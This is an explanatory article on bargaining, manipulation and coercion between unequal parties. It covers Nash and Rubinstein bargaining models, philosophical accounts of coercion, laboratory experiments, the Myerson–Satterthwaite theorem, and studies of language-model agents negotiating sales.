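# Bargaining, manipulation and coercion between unequal parties: what the models and experiments show

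## What are bargaining, manipulation and coercion, and how are they studied?

In bargaining, parties whose interests partly conflict look for terms that each prefers to no agreement. A trader and a shopper bargain over a price, an employer and a union over wages, two governments over a border. The parties are rarely equals. One may know more about what the deal is worth, need it less, or be able to hurt the other, and these advantages can lead to deception and threats as well as ordinary haggling. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists have analysed these dealings with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, while philosophers have argued over what counts as manipulation or coercion. Researchers have recently begun to study AI systems that negotiate for people and to use them as a source of data. The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks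 from Advanced AI* treats conflict between such systems as a safety problem.

### One sale, changed twice

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) introduces its experiments with the sale of a kilogram of rice, which illustrates most of the vocabulary. The buyer can get the same rice on the open market for 2.00 dollars, and the seller can sell it there for 1.00. These alternatives are the parties' outside options, meaning what each can get by leaving the negotiation. They determine each party's reservation price, which is the worst price that party would accept. At any price *p* between these two limits, the seller gains *p* − 1.00 and the buyer gains 2.00 − *p*. The gains always add up to one dollar, called the surplus, and the price determines only how the parties split it. If they cannot agree on a price, the negotiation ends in an impasse and neither party gets any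 of the surplus.

Where between 1.00 and 2.00 should the price fall? The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer in the early 1950s, now called the Nash bargaining solution: choose the price that maximises the product of the two gains,

(*p* − 1.00) × (2.00 − *p*).

At 1.20 the product of the two gains is 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.16. At 1.50 it reaches its maximum, 0.25. Maximising the sum of the gains would not determine a price, since the sum is the same at every price. Nash showed that only the product rule satisfies four conditions together: the agreement wastes no possible gain; parties in identical positions gain equally; the units used to measure a party's gains do not affect the result; and removing terms the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change it. The solution is a benchmark for two well-informed bargainers, and does not specify the offers and counter-offers by which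 they might reach it. It does depend on outside options. If another stall starts selling the rice at 1.60, the buyer's limit drops to 1.60 and the Nash price to 1.30.

Now suppose that the outside options and the surplus are the same, but only the seller knows both limits. The seller then has private information, which is information that affects the deal and that only one party knows. It can ask for 1.95 and say that this barely covers its costs, and the buyer cannot check. Miceli-Barone and colleagues summarise the standard prediction that the informed party can capture most of the surplus, for instance with a take-it-or-leave-it offer close to the other side's limit.

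In another version, both parties again know everything, but if the buyer leaves without buying, the seller can do the buyer 0.60 dollars of damage, say by blocking the door of the buyer's shop. The damage costs the seller nothing, and the buyer believes the seller would do it. The buyer would now pay up to 2.60 to avoid leaving without a deal, and the Nash price rises from 1.50 to 1.80. The seller gains 0.30 without hiding anything or doing the damage. The surplus grows to 1.60 because it is measured against what happens without a deal. The extra 0.60 is the damage that the buyer pays to avoid, and the rice is worth no more to anyone than before. If the seller can do 1.40 of damage, the price rises to 2.20, and the buyer does worse than if it had never met the seller.

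The two sellers call for different remedies. Telling the first buyer the seller's limit removes the seller's advantage, but more information doesn't help the second buyer, which already knows why it is paying 1.80. Economists use "bargaining power" to mean anything that raises a party's share of the surplus, including the ability to harm, patience, a good outside option and control over who makes the offers.

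### Manipulation

In a negotiation, manipulation means steering another party's choice, to that party's disadvantage, by shaping what it believes or notices. A seller who falsely says that 1.95 is barely more than its costs does this by lying. A party can also manipulate with true statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told it has a 90% survival rate than if told it has a 10% fatality rate, though the two figures mean the same thing.

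Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits deceit and framing, but it fits poorly with nagging and guilt trips, which people call manipulative even though they are hard to miss. A rival account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this account as the most influential but rejects it. Other theorists treat manipulation as a kind of pressure.

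The narrower definition is practical for studying bargaining because a researcher who knows the seller's true limit can compare it with what the seller claimed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with a scale on which 0 means outright lies, 1 means statements that are misleading but technically true, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means full helpfulness even against one's own interest. A seller that stays silent about its limit therefore scores 2, the neutral midpoint, which fits the common view that a seller need not volunteer its lowest price. Because the definition includes the words "to its cost", it also avoids the long argument about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that aim to improve the chooser's decision.

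### Coercion and the baseline

Manipulation changes how the other party sees its options, while coercion changes the options themselves and requires the other party to see that they have changed. In bargaining, coercion means getting another party to act by threatening to make it worse off than it would otherwise be. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls this volitional coercion, as opposed to physical coercion, in which someone pushes or imprisons the victim and the victim need not act.

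The modern discussion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his account, in which P coerces Q into not doing A when four conditions hold. P aims to keep Q from doing A. P tells Q that, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it. Q finds this credible. Q then refrains from doing A, at least partly to make the consequence less likely. In the rice sale, A is walking away without buying.

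On this analysis, a buyer who refuses to pay and finds the shop door blocked has not been coerced, because the threat did not work. Most theorists accept that, but others treat coercion as a technique that can fail. Their view is more useful for studying bargaining, because a threat that fails may be one that somebody then has to carry out. *Coercion: Nozick*, a handout for a university ethics course (*Coercion*, 2026), starts from the intuition that a successful bluff is coercive even though the bluffer could not have carried out the threat. If so, the same act can be both coercion and manipulation, because the buyer yields to a threat that they falsely believe can be carried out.

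The phrase "than it would otherwise be" is harder to apply. Threats and offers have the same logical form, in which P will bring about some consequence if and only if Q does A. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell a threat from an offer, one compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is the recipient's situation without the proposal. "Pay 1.80 or you get no rice" is an offer because a buyer who refuses stays at the baseline, whereas "Pay 1.80 or I block your door" is a threat because refusing leaves the buyer below it.

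Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and each of these words can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. The two differ in his example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave can only gain by it, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

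Michael Gorr questioned that solution, asking why the recipient's preferences should count only when the two baselines diverge, and proposed that they should always decide. But customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that cuts off people who do not pay their bills would seem to be coercing them. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the starting point for later work, held that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient *ought* to be, often because it would violate a right. On his account, a threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. This handles the electricity case, but does less well with a police officer who lawfully says "drop the gun or I will shoot", which Kiener reports that opponents of moralised definitions regard as plainly coercive.

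Baselines can be disputed in commerce too. If the rice seller has charged 1.50 for a year and now asks for 1.90, the customer is worse off than in the usual course of events. A second handout from the same course (*Coercion*, 2026) sets out Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices is merely making a poorer offer. That seems right for a shop with competitors nearby. It is less obvious if the customer turned other suppliers away because it was relying on the old price, and even less obvious if the seller drove those suppliers out. David Zimmerman argued in 1981 that an offer can itself coerce when the person making it actively keeps the other from something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job and prevents the worker from looking for another. In the terms of the rice sale, the employer has damaged the worker's outside option before bargaining.

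Game theorists avoid this problem by stipulating what each party receives if there is no deal and calculating from there, which makes the mathematics possible. Choosing those numbers also means choosing a baseline, so if the model assumes the slave's usual morning beating, the owner's proposal counts as a gain for both.

### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

To predict behaviour, game theorists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Suppose the rice buyer and seller each write down a price at the same moment, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask. If both write 1.70, that is an equilibrium, because a buyer who bids less or a seller who asks more loses the deal. Both writing 1.10 or both writing 1.90 is also an equilibrium. So is the seller asking 2.50 while the buyer bids 0.50,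 since neither can make the trade happen alone except at a loss. An equilibrium therefore need not be fair, or even good for the parties as a group, and one game can have many equilibria. Much of bargaining theory consists of adding details to the game to reduce that number, such as who makes the first offer, how much each party loses by waiting, and who knows what.

A deal also has to hold when one party could gain by breaking it. The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

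| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is therefore better whatever the partner does, so the only equilibrium of a single game is mutual defection. Both players then get 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

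Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Let *w* be the probability that another round follows the current one, and suppose that the partner cooperates until the player first defects, then defects in every later round. Steady cooperation earns the player an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *w* is one half or more. Permanent defection by both players is still an equilibrium, so a high chance of further rounds makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The payoffs in the table are the same for both players, so researchers studying unequal parties have to change the payoffs or give one player a strategy that the other lacks.

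### Where the evidence comes from

Laboratory experiments provide the strongest evidence about cause and effect. Researchers pay volunteers according to the deals they reach, assign the roles at random, and decide what each side knows. Because the researchers also set the reservation prices, they can calculate exactly how much surplus there was and who got it. But the stakes are usually modest, and the partners are often strangers who will not meet again. Coercion is the hardest to reproduce in a laboratory. Ethics boards will not let one volunteer truly harm another, so the threat is limited to a deduction from somebody's earnings.

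In tournaments and simulations, computer programs play games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, often for thousands of rounds. These methods are good for finding out which strategies do well against which opponents, and what happens when moves sometimes go wrong. However, the winner depends heavily on which other programs entered, and a strategy's success does not show that people would follow it.

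Field data from wage settlements, lawsuits, online sales or wars involve real stakes and real threats, but they usually don't include the parties' reservation prices. When talks collapse, an observer often cannot tell whether any deal would have benefited both sides. Field data also have a selection problem, because a threat that works may leave no trace in the record if nobody had to carry it out. The threats that people did carry out are therefore largely ones that failed.

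The newest source of evidence is language-model agents, which are AI systems built on large language models that send offers and messages and close deals themselves. With them, researchers can control everything they would control in a laboratory, run hundreds of negotiations cheaply and read every message. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain over ten everyday goods, each model against a copy of itself, with 80 negotiations for each of four arrangements of who knew which limits. When both sides knew both limits, buyers took on average between 50 and 56% of the surplus. When only the seller knew both, the buyer's share rose to between 58 and 70%, although theory predicts a fall. Sellers likewise did better when only the buyer knew both limits. The researchers attribute this to the uninformed side opening with an ambitious price and the informed side making concessions towards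 it.

The experiment cannot show whether this finding holds for bargaining in general or only for these five models. The agents carried no memory from one sale to the next, the goods were cheap, and the honesty scores came from GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five bargainers. A laboratory would have to reproduce the finding with people before anyone applied it to them. The evidence is more direct for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent negotiates, because the experiment tested the kind of system that would do the negotiating.

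## How does unequal power change the terms of a deal?

Nash's bargaining solution splits the surplus from the rice sale equally because nothing in the example distinguishes the buyer from the seller. If one of them can wait longer, predicting the price requires a model of the haggling itself, including offers, refusals and what each side loses by waiting. Economists still start from the model in Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982).

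### Patience and the first offer

Two players have a surplus of 1 to divide. Player 1 proposes a split. If player 2 accepts, the game ends. If player 2 refuses, player 2 proposes a split in the next round, and they keep alternating with no limit on the number of rounds. A share *x* that arrives one round later is worth only *d*1 × *x* to player 1 now, and *d*2 × *x* to player 2. A *d* of 0.9 means that 90 cents now is as good as a dollar next round, so a more patient player has a *d* closer to 1. Both players know *d*1 and *d*2.

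As with the written bids for rice, many different splits can be equilibria in the ordinary sense. Rubinstein therefore used a stricter test, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be its best choice at every point the game could reach. Suppose player 1 has a *d* of 0.9, vows to refuse anything below 0.95, and then receives an offer of 0.90. Even if player 1 got 0.95 a round later, that would be worth only 0.855 now. Player 1 would do better to accept the 0.90, so player 2 can ignore the vow.

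Only one split passes this test. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof of this by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let *m* be the least that player 1 can get in any such equilibrium when player 1 makes the offer, and let *M* be the most that player 2 can get when player 2 makes the offer.

1. If player 2 refuses player 1's offer, it gets at most *M* a round later, which is worth *d*2*M* now. It will accept anything above that, so player 1 can keep at least the rest: *m* ≥ 1 − *d*2*M*.
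2. If player 1 refuses player 2's offer, it gets at least *m* a round later, which is worth *d*1*m* now. Player 2 has to leave it that much: *M* ≤ 1 − *d*1*m*.
3. Substituting the second line into the first gives *m* ≥ 1 − *d*2(1 − *d*1*m*), and therefore *m* ≥ (1 − *d*2)/(1 − *d*1*d*2).

The same steps, applied to the most that player 1 can get and the least that player 2 can get, show that player 1 cannot get more than this either. Its share when it opens is therefore exactly

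(1 − *d*2)/(1 − *d*1*d*2).

Player 2 accepts at once because the offer is worth as much as waiting. Neither player waits in this equilibrium, and patience affects the deal only by changing what a refusal would be worth.

With *d*1 = 0.9 and *d*2 = 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, of the surplus. If player 2 had opened instead, player 1 would have got 0.9 × 0.71, or about 0.64, so making the first offer gives player 1 about 0.07 more. This advantage disappears as the rounds get shorter, but player 1 still benefits from being more patient and in the limit gets 0.68 whoever opens. If both players have a *d* of 0.9, the one who opens gets 0.53 and the other gets 0.47.

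In this model, being more patient always helps a player, but how much it helps depends on how delay hurts. The formula is therefore a better guide to who gains from patience than to the exact split. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed sum per round instead of a fixed proportion. The opening player then takes the whole surplus if their cost per round is even a cent lower than the other's. If the two costs are equal, many splits are possible, and when the costs are small, some of the equilibria involve delay. Binmore and colleagues add that there is also no single answer when a third player joins, or when the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and both have the same *d*, above 0.99.

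### What an alternative is worth

Suppose a supplier and a customer are equally patient and can create a surplus of 100 together. The supplier could get 40 by dealing with someone else, but the customer has no one else to deal with. One way to predict the deal is to give each side what it could get elsewhere and split the remaining 60 equally, which leaves the supplier with 70 and the customer with 30. This method, called splitting the difference, applies Nash's solution with the outside options as the starting point. Binmore and colleagues call it commonplace in models of wage negotiations.

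Under the rival account, the outside-option principle, each side gets 50, just as they would if the supplier had no alternative. The supplier may threaten to leave unless it gets 70, but the customer has no reason to believe the threat, because a supplier offered 50 would be leaving for an alternative worth only 40. If the alternative were worth 60, the supplier would leave rather than accept 50, so the customer would have to offer 60.

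| Supplier's alternative | Splitting the difference | Outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 40 | 70 and 30 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 | 80 and 20 | 60 and 40 |

The table assumes that offers follow each other so quickly that who opens hardly matters. In the rice sale, a second stall charging 1.60 lowered the Nash price from 1.50 to 1.30. If the rice is worth 1.00 to the seller and 2.00 to the buyer, the outside-option principle leaves the price at 1.50, because a buyer who can pay 1.50 gains nothing from a stall that charges 1.60.

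Which calculation is right depends on how talks end. The outside-option principle applies when a party has to choose to leave. But each refusal may also carry a risk that an outside event will end the talks. The supplier would then fall back on 40 and the customer on nothing, so refusing is more dangerous for the customer. Binmore and colleagues show that as this risk comes to outweigh the cost of delay, the deal approaches 70 for the supplier and 30 for the customer. For wage talks during a strike, they use what each side receives during the strike as the starting point.

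It also matters when a party can leave. In their model a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to save the deal. Shaked found in 1987 that if a party can instead leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, as in quick deals by telephone, the other side believes a "final offer" in some equilibria but not in others.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the outside-option principle against the conventional method in the laboratory and reported that the principle performed well by comparison. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, ran a broader experiment that varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance of termination and the right to move first. The results largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions, and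 the bargainers often wasted part of the surplus. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect these higher demands. Behaviour still tended to change when the predictions did.

### How far people use their advantage

With an alternative of 40, the outside-option principle predicts an equal split, which many people also regard as fair. The effect of fairness is easier to measure in games where theory predicts an unequal split. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) gave volunteers different fallbacks, which they received automatically if they failed to agree. Because nobody chooses to leave in such a game, the standard prediction is that players split the difference. An extra dollar of fallback should then add 50 cents to a player's own share and take 50 cents from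 the other's. The volunteers responded only about half that strongly. With a pie of 100 and a fallback of 40 for one side, half the predicted response would mean a split of 60 and 40 instead of 70 and 30.

In a later experiment, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) looked for conditions in which people do use their full advantage. Volunteers earned their fallbacks by doing a repetitive task. In one version of the game, both players made a single demand at the same time and received their fallbacks if the two demands added up to more than the pie. In another, they could exchange proposals freely until time ran out. About a quarter of the time, one player's fallback was more than half the pie, so that player would have lost money by accepting an equal split.

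Players used their advantage least when each made a single demand and neither fallback exceeded half. Demanding more than half is risky because the other player may do the same, and half is the only number both can guess. Players came close to the theoretical split only when they could exchange proposals freely and an equal split would have given the stronger side less than its fallback. This resembles the outside-option principle, in which an alternative also starts to matter at about half the pie. But nobody in these games could threaten to leave, so an equal split despite an alternative worth 40 is weak evidence that bargainers have considered whether a threat is credible.

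People in a stronger bargaining position sometimes give up more than theory can easily explain. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which one person could get roughly 80% of the total without any deal. Many pairs still split the total equally, so the stronger person got much less than they could have had by refusing to agree. The pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the agreement together, which may have made it awkward for the stronger person to insist on more. In 1985 Hoffman and Spitzer let some volunteers win the stronger position in a game of skill. Winning it made little difference by itself. People exploited the position when they had won it and the instructions also made clear that this was acceptable, and the instructions had more effect than winning.

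### When the weaker party refuses

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and a responder can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Rubinstein's formula covers this case if *d*2 is zero, since a responder who gets no later round gains nothing by waiting. The proposer should then take everything, or all but a cent. In the dictator game, the responder cannot refuse. A self-interested proposer would keep nearly everything in both games, so comparing them helps to separate generosity from fear of refusal. Proposers typically give less as dictators than in the ultimatum game, but many still give something, which suggests that both motives affect what they give.

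Responders seem more likely to refuse an unequal split when the proposer passed over a fair one than when nothing fairer was possible. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues (2003) in which the proposer could choose between only two splits. Responders refused a demand for 80% of the pie much more often when the other option was an equal split than when it was a demand for 100% or 20%, although refusing meant giving up the same 20% in each case. In a similar experiment, Werner Güth and colleagues (2001) found that proposers demanded 85% much less often when the alternative was exactly half than when it was 45% or 55%.

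The stronger side usually loses more from a refusal. If the proposer has asked for 80 out of 100, the responder gives up 20 by refusing and the proposer loses 80. If responders always accept an equal split, a proposer who asks for 80 does better on average only if responders accept that demand more than five times in eight. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, note that demands above 80% are generally refused too often to be profitable, yet some people keep making them even after plenty of practice.

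Their own experiment tested how an option to leave affects Rubinstein's bargaining game. The pie shrank by 10% each round, and in some sessions either player could leave on their turn, which gave each of them a third of the pie. In theory, the player who makes the first offer gets 53% and the other gets 47%, so two rational players who care only about money would never leave for a third. Some sessions included robots that always insisted on 70%. When nobody could leave, people copied the robots' demand, hoping to pass for someone who would never give way, and this delayed agreement. When volunteers knew that robots were taking part, the option to leave made this bluffing much less common. It also shortened the bargaining, with or without robots.

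The option to leave did not make the pairs richer overall, because people used it too often. Some left rather than accept unequal terms, even though they lost money by leaving. Someone who leaves when offered 40 out of 100 gives up about 7 and costs the other player about 27. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of getting less than the other player. They argue that someone who was just stubborn about getting half would have stayed, since leaving guarantees less than half. An alternative that theory treats as irrelevant can therefore still protect a weaker party, because the other side cannot be sure they won't use it.

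### Do language models respond to leverage?

People respond to bargaining power less than theory predicts, and some language models hardly respond to it at all. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested four small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) by having each negotiate the sale of a house with a copy of itself. The asking price was 240,000 dollars, the buyer could pay at most 235,000 and the seller would accept no less than 225,000. In an earlier experiment with the same limits, people typically settled at 230,000, midway between those limits. The models' median prices were between 225,000 and 228,500.

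The researchers then rewrote the instructions to create six situations: a strong seller, a strong buyer, a weak buyer, a weak seller, both sides weak and both strong. A strong seller had keen interest from others and no need to hurry. A weak seller wanted to get rid of the house in a recession, whatever happened. A weak buyer had small children, a cramped flat and no other house in view. The reservation prices stayed the same throughout. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models also received details of the house and of recent sales nearby:

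| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

GPT-4o-mini sold at the seller's minimum every time, and GPT-4.1-nano almost always sold at the buyer's maximum. With o4-mini, a desperate seller got $8,700 more than a confident one. With GPT-4.1-mini, a weak buyer paid more than a strong one, but the seller's position made no difference. Without the details of the house, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini settled at $225,000 in all six situations.

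Shah and colleagues described how each side conceded by fitting an S-shaped curve to its offers, *y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*), where *y* is the offer at turn *x*. The anchor *d* is the price around which the offers move, 2*b* is the total distance the party moves, *a* sets how quickly it moves, and *c* sets when. They then calculated "burstiness", the speed of the fastest concession (*a* times *b*, after rescaling), and a rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns. The index is near 1 for a party that holds firm except for one short burst of concessions, and near 0 for one that concedes steadily. In the original sale, human buyers scored 0.64 for rigidity and GPT-4.1-mini as buyer scored 0.008. As a buyer, o4-mini made its fastest concessions when it was in the strong position and had the least reason to concede.

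The prices are better evidence than the curves, because most of these negotiations lasted five or six turns, which is very little data for fitting a curve with four parameters. But some models may have settled at 225,000 only because the buyer's instructions named it as a target. The situations also changed the alternatives and the urgency together. Under the outside-option principle, a bargainer may be right to ignore an alternative that is no better than the deal it expects, but it would be wrong to ignore urgency, which corresponds to patience in Rubinstein's model.

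Newer models do respond to patience when the instructions state it as a number. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. A buyer and a seller bargained over a supply contract, and only the buyer knew how high demand would be. Both agents knew the patience value, *d*, of each side. In the main experiment the pairs of values, buyer first, were 0.9 and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and 0.9 and 0.4. If both sides also knew the demand, Rubinstein's formula would give a buyer who makes the first offer about 16% of the surplus when the buyer's *d* is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9, and about 94% when the values are reversed. The stated patience explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced.

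The models were less good at taking the losses from delay into account. They took 2.98 rounds on average, where theory predicts 1.25. Based on the stated values of *d*, delay and other inefficiencies destroyed about a third of the available surplus. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also suggests that impatience weakens a bargainer's position. Gemini-2.5-Flash closed its deals quickly as a buyer and captured less of the surplus, though the comparison between models cannot show that haste was the cause. Liang and Xu set all outside options to zero, so their result does not show whether newer models use an outside option better than the four small models did.

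A person's patience depends on circumstances, such as rent due on Friday, but an agent's patience can also be set in its instructions. Liang and Xu point out that a principal can give its agent any *d*, regardless of how much the principal really loses from delay, and that the choice affects how much the principal earns. The most profitable value differed by role and by model, so telling an agent to be as patient as possible does not always earn the most.

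## Why does private information block deals that would benefit both sides?

Rubinstein's bargainers agree on the first offer because each knows exactly what the other would accept. Suppose instead that each knows only its own limit. A rice buyer would pay up to 0.60 dollars and the seller would take anything above 0.40, but each thinks the other's limit could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Hoping for a better price, the buyer bids less than 0.60 and the seller asks for more than 0.40. If the bid is below the ask, they make no deal, although both would have gained at 0.50. This can happen even if neither makes a mistake, given what it knows. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no way of organising the negotiation can remove this problem entirely.

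### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible good, under these conditions:

- Each party knows its own value for the good, but sees the other's as a random draw, independent of its own, from a range in which every value is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal would benefit both sides.
- Both parties care only about their expected gain in money.
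- Taking part is voluntary, so no party that knows its own value expects to lose by bargaining.
- Nobody outside adds money, and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the two sides trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

The proof can cover haggling, sealed bids and every other set of rules because of a result called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a clerk could ask both parties for their values in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the resulting deal. Neither party could gain by lying to the clerk, because a party that did would also have gained by playing differently in the original procedure, and in an equilibrium no one can. The proof therefore only has to show that, without outside money, no clerk can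 both get honest answers and complete every deal that would benefit both sides.

Suppose that both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the clerk completes every good deal. A buyer with value *v* then gets the good with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value, *v* + *e*, could claim that its value is only *v*. It would pay the same and get the good equally often, but the good would be worth *e* more to it, so on average it would gain *ev* more than an honest buyer with value *v*. The clerk has to let it gain at least that much by telling the truth. Adding up these increments from 0 to *v* gives every buyer a gain of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible buyers. The same reasoning gives the seller an average gain of at least 1/6.

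The clerk therefore needs 1/3, but trade produces an average surplus of only 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that an outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6, as much as the average surplus from trade. Without that subsidy, the clerk has to give up some deals that would benefit both sides. Giving them up lowers the payments needed to reward honesty, because a buyer who understates its value is now more likely to go without the good.

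Fully efficient trade can be possible when the theorem's conditions don't hold. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. Only a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3 can both gain from trading. A fixed price of 2 completes that deal every time and gives nobody a reason to lie. But if there is even a small chance of each value in between, no procedure can complete every deal that would benefit both sides. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the condition about money and assumed instead that people want the good more as they get richer. They showed that fully efficient trade is then possible if preferences do not respond too strongly to private information. The paper also cites a series of results in which the inefficiency disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

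### How much surplus is lost?

The theorem proves that there is a loss but not how large it is. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) gives the standard example for measuring it. The buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are again equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. As with the written bids for rice, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

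In one equilibrium of this game, the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the buyer raises its bid *b* by a cent, it gains some extra deals, each worth *v* − *b*, but it also pays half a cent more in every deal it would have made anyway. The seller's asks are spread evenly from 1/4 upwards, so the number of those deals is proportional to *b* − 1/4. The gain and the loss balance when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, which gives the buyer's formula. Similar reasoning gives the seller's formula.

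The bid reaches the ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. A buyer who would pay 0.60 bids about 0.48 and a seller who would take 0.40 asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade. A mutually beneficial deal is possible in half of all pairs and is worth 1/3 on average, so the possible surplus averages 1/6 per pair. The parties actually trade in 9/32 of all pairs, with an average combined gain of 1/2, so the actual surplus averages 9/64 per pair. This is 27/32, or about 84%, of what is possible. The parties miss the least valuable 44% of the beneficial deals.

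Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can achieve more than this when values are uniformly distributed, and other arrangements achieve less. The table gives results for the same distribution, and its last three columns are percentages of the possible surplus.

| Procedure | Good deals completed | Surplus realised | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
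| Both name a price, trade at the midpoint | 56% | 84% | 42% | 42% |
| Fixed price of 0.50 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Seller makes one final offer | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| A broker controls the trade and maximises its own profit | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The broker keeps the other 25%. In Rubinstein's model, a party with more bargaining power takes more of a fixed surplus. With private information, using that power also destroys some of the surplus. A seller that can make a single final offer asks for (1 + *c*)/2, which is above its cost, risking the sale to get a better price. Compared with the midpoint rule, the seller gains 8 percentage points and the buyer loses 17.

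A fixed price does worse than the midpoint rule here, but neither side can change it by lying. McAfee (2007) found in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

In experiments by Kathleen Valley and colleagues, cited in Larsen's *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2020), bargainers who could communicate did better than the theorem allows. The theorem assumes that people lie about their limits whenever lying benefits them, which may not be true of real bargainers. Larsen also cites Max Bazerman and colleagues, who argued that people may care about each other's gains and may be bad at imitating someone who values the item differently.

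### Waiting as proof

Sealed bids give each party only one chance to act. In longer negotiations, how long a party is willing to wait can be evidence of its position. Suppose a good costs the seller nothing and is worth either 100 or 60 to the buyer, and only the buyer knows which. If the seller knew, the two would split the surplus equally, at a price of 50 or 30. Any buyer can claim that its value is 60. But a buyer with a value of 100 gains 50 by buying now, or 70 by waiting for the lower price. Waiting is not worthwhile for this buyer if the delay reduces the value of gains by two-sevenths or more. A buyer with a value of 60 gains only 10 by paying 50 now, so it would rather wait and gain 30, which is worth about 21 today if the reduction is two-sevenths.

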